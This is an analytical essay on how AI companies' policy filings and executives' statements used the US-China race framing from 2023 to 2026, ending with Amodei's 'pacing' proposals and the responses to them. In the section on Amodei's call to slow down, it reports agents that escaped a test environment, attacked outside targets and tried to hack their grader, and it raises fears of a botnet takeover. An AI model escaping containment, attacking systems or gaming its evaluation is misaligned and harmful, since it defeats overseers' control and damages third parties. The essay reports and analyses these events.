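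Anthropic's proposals on chips were the most detailed of the four filings. It asked the government to control Nvidia's H20, which the rules did not then cover. Anthropic acknowledged that the H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training, but argued that the chip excels at generating text, a basic part of reinforcement learning. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The diffusion rule let middle-tier buyers order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic asked for a lower limit and more money for enforcement.

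Anthropic wrote that existing controls had "effectively constrained" America's competitors from making significant advances. This claim is surprising six weeks after R1, in a filing that cited R1 as a warning. A more careful claim would be that China would have advanced further without the controls, which may well be true but is harder to prove.

Anthropic's proposals on laboratory security follow from its proposals on chips, because a spy who steals a finished model gets the product of the computing power that the chip controls were meant to deny. Anthropic asked for secure channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies, new security standards for the computers that train and run models, and faster clearances for staff. It also suggested using government purchasing rules to reward companies for better security. These measures would have required some money and effort from Anthropic,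 but they would also have given it free intelligence and protected its main asset.

Anthropic projected that training one frontier model in 2027 would take about five gigawatts, and proposed that the United States build 50 more gigawatts for AI by that year. It warned that American developers might otherwise move abroad, and that authoritarian regimes were already courting them with cheap power. Its footnotes cite articles about the Middle East, so the authoritarian threat in this section isn't China. The developers also partly control this threat, because they can turn the regimes down.

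On government adoption, Anthropic proposed giving every federal worker an AI assistant, an idea Clark later recommended to Congress. This would bring the company business directly. Its economic monitoring proposals were for the Census Bureau to ask more about AI and for the White House to work with Congress on how AI might change the tax base. Anthropic gains little from either of these, and neither concerns China.

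Anthropic's submission left out both fair use and preemption, although authors were suing the company over the books it had trained on. Asking for them would have done almost no harm to its standing with this administration. The omission is only weak evidence that its priorities lay elsewhere, because OpenAI, Google and Meta were already asking for both and Anthropic would benefit from anything they won.

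### Google's burdens and Meta's open models

Google wrote the least geopolitical of the four filings. It said that "we are in a global AI competition", but it named China only in an argument about patents. The number of American patents granted to China had grown by more than 30% in a year. Google feared that foreign owners would use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American companies, so it wanted to preserve a procedure for challenging weak patents. Google would want that procedure anyway, because it is a frequent target of patent suits, many of them from American firms.

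Five weeks before Google sent its submission to the White House, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI. The submission didn't repeat this claim and referred to "American values" instead. The two positions are compatible, but a company that saw competition between democracies and autocracies as its main reason for acting would probably have mentioned it in twelve pages on national AI policy.

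On export controls, Google argued that the diffusion rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", and Google is one of those providers. It supported the aim of protecting national security and, like Anthropic, wanted a better-funded enforcement agency. Google rents out computing power in many countries, so any limit on chips abroad can lose it customers, whereas Anthropic mainly buys computing power. Although Google owned part of Anthropic, the two disagreed, and each took the position one would expect from its business.

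Google also used the security argument against American competitors. It urged the government to rely less on "legacy vendors" that it considered a national security risk, and to consider action against restrictive licensing and bundling. It named no company, but Microsoft fits the description. Google also opposed making developers liable for customers' misuse, and wrote that governments should generally not impose checkpoints on AI model development. Sixteen months later, Hassabis proposed tests that models would have to pass before entering the American market, so the filing is a poor guide to at least his later views.

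Meta devoted most of its filing to open models. It called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and argued that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard and embed authoritarian values in it. It also wanted federal agencies to use open models. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta presented them as a foundation for handling sensitive data securely in fields such as national security and logistics.

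The concern about values has some basis, since R1 avoids subjects that Beijing censors. But anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on those subjects. Chinese users can likewise remove whatever democratic values Llama contains. Meta's argument about dependence is stronger. Developers who build on a Chinese model may stay with its tools and later versions, and the United States might lose influence as a result. Platformer pointed out that Meta didn't mention the Chinese researchers who had adapted Llama for military use.

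### Which requests were older than DeepSeek

Platformer concluded that OpenAI and Meta both "invoke the rise of DeepSeek" to justify policies they had already lobbied for. The record supports this, and also shows that the argument about China was older in some cases than in others.

Fair use is the clearest case. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all argued the same to the Copyright Office in 2023. On January 13, 2025, a week before R1, OpenAI complained in its Economic Blueprint that developers in other countries ignore the rights of copyright owners, and that the same works would end up benefiting other economies. Two months later, OpenAI had turned this complaint about unfairness into a warning that America would lose the race. Lehane acknowledged part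 of the change when he described the copyright proposals as an update to the Blueprint.

OpenAI's request for preemption dated back to at least August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, arguing in part that federal policy would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Google and Meta also objected to the bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave it cautious support. Altman had already favored federal rules in his 2023 testimony, but he was then asking for a licensing agency. By 2025 OpenAI wanted the same freedom from state rules in exchange for only voluntary cooperation.

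OpenAI had also linked its requests on investment and infrastructure to authoritarian competition before DeepSeek's R1 made that competition so visible. The Economic Blueprint estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and warned that the money would go to projects backed by China if America didn't attract it. Altman had already asked for infrastructure and commercial diplomacy in his op-ed of July 2024.

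Meta had connected open models to American power for at least a year. In comments to the Commerce Department in March 2024, Meta (2024) argued that making American technology the world's standard would "embed our innovation and values" in AI. It warned that restrictions would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*. In November 2024, Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) described how Lockheed Martin and other contractors were using Llama in national security work. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) recounts that Reuters had just reported the Chinese military research and that a bill in Congress threatened to stop American companies from releasing open weights. Meta therefore had a strong reason to stress its patriotism that month. It could later name DeepSeek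 as a specific Chinese competitor.

Anthropic's main requests were old too, and it also used DeepSeek to support them. Amodei had asked senators for both chip controls and safety tests in July 2023. His case for controlling the supply chain had always included keeping AI from America's adversaries, so the geopolitical argument for chip controls wasn't new. But he had justified mandatory tests by the danger that AI would help people carry out biological attacks, and named no country. In 2025 Anthropic kept that argument but added that tests were imperative "as China advances". Anthropic is therefore open to the same criticism on testing as OpenAI is on fair use, that it attached a geopolitical argument to a request first made on other grounds. The criticism is less serious in Anthropic's case because a Chinese model really had answered the dangerous questions.

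### When an old request gains a new reason

Events can strengthen the case for an old request, so a company has good reason to cite them. A fairer test is whether R1 changed anything the request depends on.

R1 helped Meta's case most. Before it appeared, officials could hope that restricting American open models would leave the rest of the world, including China, with nothing nearly as good. Afterwards, developers who couldn't get Llama could use R1, so the restrictions would have protected less and given up more. CNAS had made the race argument for open models before R1, and IFP (2025), a think tank's response to the same White House request, also supported American open models. Neither organisation sells AI, so the argument has support from people without Meta's commercial motive.

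R1 also provided a sound reason for Anthropic's H20 proposal. It showed that a Chinese company could get impressive reasoning from reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers, a task the H20 does well. OpenAI's suggestion to extend controls to chips for inference and reinforcement learning rests on the same logic. Because two competitors with different views on exports both saw this gap in the controls, it is less likely that Anthropic invented the problem to suit itself.

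R1 gave much weaker support to the argument for fair use. DeepSeek made it mainly by training an earlier model with reinforcement learning, which automatically rewarded correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics. The earlier model had needed an enormous amount of text, so data still mattered, but the advance that alarmed Washington came from the training method. R1 showed that the American lead was small, so any handicap mattered more, but it didn't show that copyright was one of the larger ones.

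The case for preemption gained least from R1, which provided no evidence that state laws had slowed American developers. Most of the 781 bills were only proposals. Companies that aren't racing China also wanted preemption. PYMNTS reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase asked for it, and Axios reports that IBM and the lobbying group TechNet did too. Uber and JPMorgan Chase presumably want one set of rules because complying with it is cheaper than complying with fifty. The same motive is enough to explain OpenAI's request, although Lehane may also have believed what he wrote about China.

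### What the July plan adopted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It opens with a statement from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan has no legal force, but Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, on data centre permits, exports of American AI, and what he called "woke AI" in government.

The companies did best on the requests they shared. The plan includes faster permits for data centres, a stronger electricity grid and wider federal use of AI. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) observes that the plan also strongly favours open models, which was Meta's central request. Semafor describes the new approach to spreading American technology as "the more the merrier", in contrast to Biden's attempts to contain China by limiting its spread. The Commerce Department had already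 announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule. That decision favoured Google's position and removed the framework that OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed to amend.

On preemption, the companies got federal pressure on the states but no new law. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by a privacy professionals' association, explains that the plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they distribute certain federal funds, and to limit the funding if those rules may make it less effective. Congress had just declined to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. No plan could override those laws by itself, as Lehane had recognised in a footnote to his letter.

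The plan doesn't mention copyright, despite requests from OpenAI, Google and Meta. IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright infringement, so leaving it out may have been the safest political choice. But Trump took the companies' side in his speech at the launch. According to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, he suggested that strict enforcement would hinder American companies in competing with China. The argument about China had evidently persuaded him, or at least given him a convenient reason, but it didn't lead to a policy.

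Anthropic got some of what it wanted. The plan supports government testing of AI systems and closer cooperation on security, but does not require developers to test their models. The government restricted H20 sales in April, but announced in July, days before the plan came out, that it would allow them again.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, welcomes its support for infrastructure, federal adoption and testing, and points out that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's own filing. It also argues that strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers remain crucial. Publicly asking for strict controls just after the government had relaxed them carried some political risk, though Anthropic accompanied the request with praise.

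Joel Kaplan, who runs global policy at Meta, was more enthusiastic. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview, he said that the federal government had so far got AI policy "the most right" and that the country would simply have to win the race. Meta had reason to be pleased, because the government had endorsed open models, which Meta had called essential to beating China. But on July 30, a week after the plan appeared, Zuckerberg published the letter in which he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

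## How the framing changed from 2023 to 2026

Executives may change what they say about China because the facts about AI have changed, because they are addressing a different audience, or because their company stands to gain from a different argument. Often more than one of these reasons applies, so timing alone seldom proves a motive. Timing can still rule out some explanations, especially when an executive supports a new argument with old evidence.

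### Global rules in 2023

In the spring of 2023 the leaders of AI companies often described the risks as a problem that all countries shared. On May 30, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no country, and several Chinese scientists signed it.

On June 10, less than four weeks after his Senate testimony, Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the Chinese government supports. He praised China's AI researchers, asked them to help make AI systems follow human intentions, and argued that more powerful AI made international cooperation more important. In Washington he had called American leadership critical, but the two appearances differed only in emphasis, because he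 had also told the senators that nuclear inspections were a good precedent for international AI rules.

By July 2024 Altman was writing that either democracies or authoritarian states would lead in AI, with no third option. New facts about China explain little of this change. He cited Putin's remark and China's plan to lead by 2030, but both dated from 2017, so he could have cited them in Beijing. His audience had changed from researchers to American voters and officials. OpenAI also now needed far more computing power, which made it more dependent on Washington, and it had little business to lose in China, where it had never offered ChatGPT.

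The change in framing may also have been sincere. China and the United States signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but no international body with power over AI companies followed. An executive who had hoped for one could reasonably have decided by the summer of 2024 that a single country would have to set the rules for AI.

### The November 2024 election

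Altman's main argument hardly changed when Trump won. The day after the election, he congratulated Trump and wrote that the United States had to keep its lead in AI with democratic values, much as he had in his July op-ed. But he and his company dropped other parts of his position over the following months. He had asked for global norms and an international body in the op-ed, and Lehane's five strategies of March 2025 included neither. In May, Altman called approval before release disastrous, although he had once proposed a licensing agency himself.

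Amodei also changed his emphasis more than his requests. In his January op-ed with Pottinger, he stressed America more than he had in his October essay, but he still asked for export controls.

The main technical news from China in those nine weeks was DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built. Few people in Washington paid attention to it until R1 followed. Altman's audience had therefore changed much more than the facts about Chinese AI. OpenAI's interests were changing as well. On January 21, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres for OpenAI. The company said the project would secure American leadership in AI. A project of that size needs permits, power lines and official goodwill, so Altman had good commercial reasons to stress the parts of his argument that Trump already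 liked.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and many commentators took it as proof that export controls had failed. Nine days after the release, Amodei published an essay arguing that they had misread it. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as cheap as DeepSeek's was roughly in line with the trend. To him, the surprise was that a Chinese company had built it first. He also thought the use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning was so new that several companies could still get large gains from it cheaply, but that this would not last.

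He expected companies to spend their savings on training even better models. By 2026 or 2027, a model smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips. If China could get those chips, there would be two AI powers, and if it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. He added that AI could help build better AI, so even a temporary lead might last.

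Amodei had wanted tight control of the chip supply since 2023, so his request didn't originate with R1. The essay also served Anthropic's commercial interests. Nvidia had just lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that cheap models would make expensive ones pointless, and Amodei was telling them that huge spending would still pay off. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no reason to help Amodei, had already supported his main claim. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

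The forecast has been only moderately accurate. By January 2026 Hassabis estimated that Chinese models were months behind, and Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further that summer. Amodei could reply that Washington never enforced the controls as strictly as he had asked.

Altman first responded to R1 as a commercial competitor. He wrote on X that it was impressive, particularly for its price, that competition was "invigorating", and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. That week he also told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models and would have a smaller lead than before. Less than seven weeks later, Lehane warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America. The speaker had changed, and the audience had shifted from customers and developers to officials who were writing a policy, but R1 was still the same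 model.

OpenAI continued to treat DeepSeek as a geopolitical event. In its newsletter, *The Prompt*, OpenAI (2025) described four possible futures for global AI, some led by the United States and some by China. In another issue, it marked a year since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model by asking where America still led.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei still thought that slowing AI development substantially was untenable. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked the whole industry to do it. He used the term "pacing" for slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, and said that training and technical progress would continue.

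Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and, without being asked to, attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

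In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei treated AI that improves AI as a reason to get ahead, because it might make a lead permanent. By September 2026, it was his main reason to slow down. The two arguments are compatible, since a process that escapes its developers' control could also have benefited whoever started it first, but his emphasis had shifted from the benefit to the danger.

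Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have the faults researchers need to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning is a good argument against the pause Musk and others wanted in 2023, but it fits less well with his testimony that July. He told senators that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, although he was describing a side effect of safety tests.

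His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, training methods and incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law would otherwise forbid it.
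3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), evaluators would get desks and company laptops and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove material for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, but the evaluators could say publicly when a removal mattered.

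For the second step, Amodei preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do, because he thought companies could more easily get around limits on computing power. A model able to break out of common sandboxes, for example, would need certified evidence of good behaviour before release. For the third, he described four possible agreements with Beijing, in order of difficulty. He considered a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible. A global body could test models before release, but he thought it would be hard to give it any power. He saw a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, as just about possible, and a full pause as unlikely any time soon.

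### How much slowdown the lead allows

Amodei set a limit on the second step. He wrote that democracies can slow down by no more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, or else Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore called for caution and made a version of the race claim in the same essay.

A little arithmetic shows how tight the ceiling could be. Suppose that the American lead is L months and that both countries' developers have been progressing at the same speed. Suppose also that a fraction c of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, so that when Americans slow down, Chinese developers slow down by that fraction as much. The total delay that American companies can accept before China catches up is

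delay = L / (1 − c).

With a six-month lead and no copying, US developers can accept a six-month delay. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying, they can accept twelve months, which is only the low end of the one to two years Amodei hopes for. So his plan needs a larger lead, an agreement with China, or a way to slow Chinese developers.

He chose to rely heavily on the last of these. According to Parekh, he wants to keep the lead as large as possible by denying China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling, remote access to chips, distillation and the theft of model weights. If a crackdown ended all copying in the second example, Chinese developers would slow to half speed, and American companies could also slow to half speed for years without losing their lead. Parekh concludes that the safety agenda and the export-control agenda "are now the same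 agenda". Combining them makes the plan more coherent, but it also gives people who doubt that export controls work a reason to doubt the safety plan.

### Who agreed, and to what

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman and Hassabis agreed later that day. Parekh adds that Microsoft's chief executive also agreed, while Nvidia's had argued two days earlier against slowing down. Neither account mentions a reply from Zuckerberg, who had written in August that delaying American releases by a month could endanger the country's lead.

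The executives who replied promised very different amounts. Altman said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and that the company would also admit evaluators with "employee-like access" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Hassabis called the direction correct, said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk expressed support in three words but committed SpaceX to nothing, and he didn't explain how a slowdown fitted with his statement in February that China would dominate without American breakthroughs. Berkowitz found Musk's support startling because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls to slow down, though he had signed the 2023 pause letter.

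Trump rejected pacing almost immediately. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he said it would hand China an advantage, and on September 14 he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech wrote three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since.

OpenAI returned to the subject on September 21, when its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, and said that the United States should lead. Constantin reports that Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Standards are a milder request than a slowdown, and the post still lists among OpenAI's goals building an automated AI researcher, the kind of work whose speed Amodei wants to limit.

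### What had changed by September

The facts had changed. The July incident happened at OpenAI, and both companies had described AI's growing role in AI research. Amodei's account is consistent on this point, since both of his reasons arose after his January essay.

The audience had changed too. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, begins with September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had 172 million views. Berkowitz notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that some legislators wanted to force a pause. He thought putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies' own employees were another audience, and Constantin mentions a call from 1,134 of them in July. Coxon's resignation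 may have affected when Amodei published, but Amodei could hardly have arranged a programme of outside evaluators in four days.

Commercial interest is harder to assess. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares. If every company slowed by the same proportion, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage", so supporting the second step would require little sacrifice.

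But under the checkpoints he prefers, the company with the most capable model would reach each one first and might have to wait there while its competitors caught up. The leader would lose the most, and companies that are behind would have a selfish reason to agree.

The agreement was partly a return to an old position for Altman. He had wanted an international authority in 2023, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI had again proposed a body that could slow AI development. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Outsiders can't tell whether the delay cost OpenAI a lucrative share sale, or much less because investors were nervous after the July incident.

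### The Washington summit

Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington less than two weeks after dismissing Amodei's argument. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the White House announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control. Beijing didn't immediately comment. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

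The channel is a modest step, easier than any of Amodei's four agreements because neither side has to give anything up. It could still matter if, for example, escaped AI agents attacked Chinese computers from American ones, because officials in Beijing would need to learn quickly that the United States hadn't attacked deliberately. The channel also shows that the two governments could cooperate on AI while one of them was describing it as a race.

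### Two essays on November 30

Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He also praised the White House for the hotline with China. Most of the essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

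Parekh thinks the most far-reaching part of Amodei's outline got the least attention. It would let the government stop a company from training a model, whereas his June plan would only have let it block a release. Days after the June plan appeared, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for about three weeks. Amodei now wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But he is still asking for the kind of power that had just hurt his company, and that is better evidence of his sincerity than anything in the September essay.

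Amodei also opposed two things that AI companies often want. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. On China, he argued that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supported three bills on chips.

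OpenAI's essay, by Altman and Brockman, looks at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. From the national perspective, they write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. This applies to China as much as to the United States, and differs sharply from the choice between two worlds that Altman offered in 2024. They propose evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new level. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If that's right, a democratic government that built such a system first might not control it either.

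Constantin reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Companies' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and counted its parts in the same way. More seriously, perplexity can miss the gains that matter. For example, the reinforcement learning that made R1 good at reasoning doesn't aim to improve the prediction of ordinary text. Models far weaker than GPT-4 already predicted text better than people do, so the score can't easily show how far a system exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by tying the first threshold to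 whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Which proposals bind anyone

Neither essay created a legal duty, though Amodei's legislation would if enacted. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where its first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

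| Proposal or step | Who has accepted it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, which has started; OpenAI, which promised to follow | No outside authority, but Anthropic's evaluators can publish what they find |
| A 14-day limit on using new models to build the next ones | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026), which supports similar evaluators | The companies that signed it | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
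| US-China incident channel | The United States and, according to the White House, China | Neither government |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | Nobody with the power to enact it | A government agency, if it became law |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | OpenAI, in principle | Nobody named |

The closest binding rules are state laws in California and New York, which Amodei wants to strengthen.

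Berkowitz reports that in September David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models for a time, and Anthropic had let evaluators in and adopted the 14-day limit. These actions partly meet Sacks's challenge, but outsiders can't tell from them how much more slowly either company's models improved, which is what pacing is meant to affect.

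### Whether slowing down helps China

Trump and Sacks both argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. They are right at least that any American delay that Chinese developers don't share shortens the lead.

Amodei replies that his ceiling stops the slowdown before China gets ahead. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that in December Amodei said he would support a full pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. This was softer than his position a week earlier, when he called a pause undesirable. But he had already judged such an agreement unlikely, so his conditional support committed him to little.

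His critics could press harder on a practical weakness of the ceiling: nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and companies have reasons to misstate it. Altman claimed in October that his unreleased models were far ahead of China's, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A slowdown planned to use up most of the estimated lead could therefore last longer than the real one. Trump's position, meanwhile, is hard to reconcile with his decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Like a slowdown, those sales help Chinese developers catch up, but they give the United States no extra time for safety work.

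Mowshowitz criticises the plan for doing too little. He supports pacing, but thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which leads others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also "accelerates the field".

### Lead in what?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that different countries can lead in model benchmarks, cyberattack, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in ordinary institutions, and that a gap matters when it lets one side do something the other can't stop. He notes that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China by available estimates, but that drones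 also need minerals, factories and trained crews.

This is a fair criticism of the September essay, which says only that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. It is less fair to Amodei's work as a whole, because his January and June essays explain how a lead could become military power. His claim would be better and easier to test if it named the capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

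Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. Amodei mostly avoids this contradiction by covering both cases. He writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies. His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks is weaker, because he writes in the same essay that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

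Bauschard's last objection is hard to answer. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American development before the advantage became permanent. Maximizing the American lead could make such action more likely, while an incident channel or a slowdown that Chinese officials could observe might reduce the risk.

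### What Beijing has said

China had set out its position well before Amodei's essays. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and objects to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. It therefore directly rejects a coalition of democracies that denies China chips. It also calls for AI to remain under human control, so Xi's remark in Washington repeated a three-year-old official position. The remark is poor evidence that the incidents of 2026 had changed his mind, though its consistency with the earlier position suggests the concern is lasting.

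In mid-September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was reconsidering its pace the way American companies were. Parekh thought Beijing, like Washington, was leaving the matter to the companies.

Chinese officials would have an obvious objection to Amodei's third step, under which China would accept limits while the United States works to keep it behind. His comparison with the arms treaties of the 1970s doesn't answer this objection. The Soviet Union signed the first one in 1972, when it had roughly matched the American arsenal and each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. China would be signing while it was behind, and satellites can't show how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing.

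Amodei's best answer is that countries sometimes accept unequal agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. A similar bargain on AI would have to offer Beijing something it wants, and one of its most consistent requests is an end to the chip controls that Amodei wants to tighten.

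## Academic studies of race rhetoric and AI lobbying

Researchers have asked how often geopolitical framing appears, whether it is accurate, and whether it changes policy. These questions need separate answers, since a common argument can be false and policymakers can ignore an accurate one. None of the answers shows why an executive uses the framing.

Academic debate about AI race rhetoric began before ChatGPT. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The paper accepted that the narrative reflected some real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

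At least one of the five leaders, Zuckerberg, was using the argument by then. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming academic paper, recounts his 2018 Senate testimony after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The warning was reasonable, since Chinese companies were strong in facial recognition, but he was already using China as an argument against regulation six years before his essay on open models.

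### How often the framing appears

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, comes closest to a count of race rhetoric in AI lobbying, though it relies on news coverage. It analysed 100 articles about AI regulation: 25 that researchers had shared with one another, and 75 from Reuters around three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article and recorded the tactics used to influence regulation and the arguments offered in support. They found such arguments in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). "National interest", which includes warnings about falling behind and the AI race, came third, just ahead of competitiveness (12).

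The race argument was therefore present in at most 15 of the 100 articles, but this is weak evidence of how often executives use it. Journalists choose what to quote, and the category covers any country or bloc, so a European's warning about falling behind America would count. The articles were also difficult to code, and the two readers at first recorded exactly the same tactics for only 21 of them and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. The study also treats these arguments as attempts to justify industry's capture of regulation, so an accurate warning about China could count as well as a false one.

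Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate subcommittee's six AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, including those at which Altman and Amodei testified. She sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third belief AI nationalism.

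Leach doesn't report how often each man expressed this belief, so her study can't show whether Altman relied on it more than Amodei did. Her category is also broader than geopolitical framing. For example, it includes a remark in which Altman said new laws shouldn't stop innovation by small companies and open-source developers, but didn't mention any other country.

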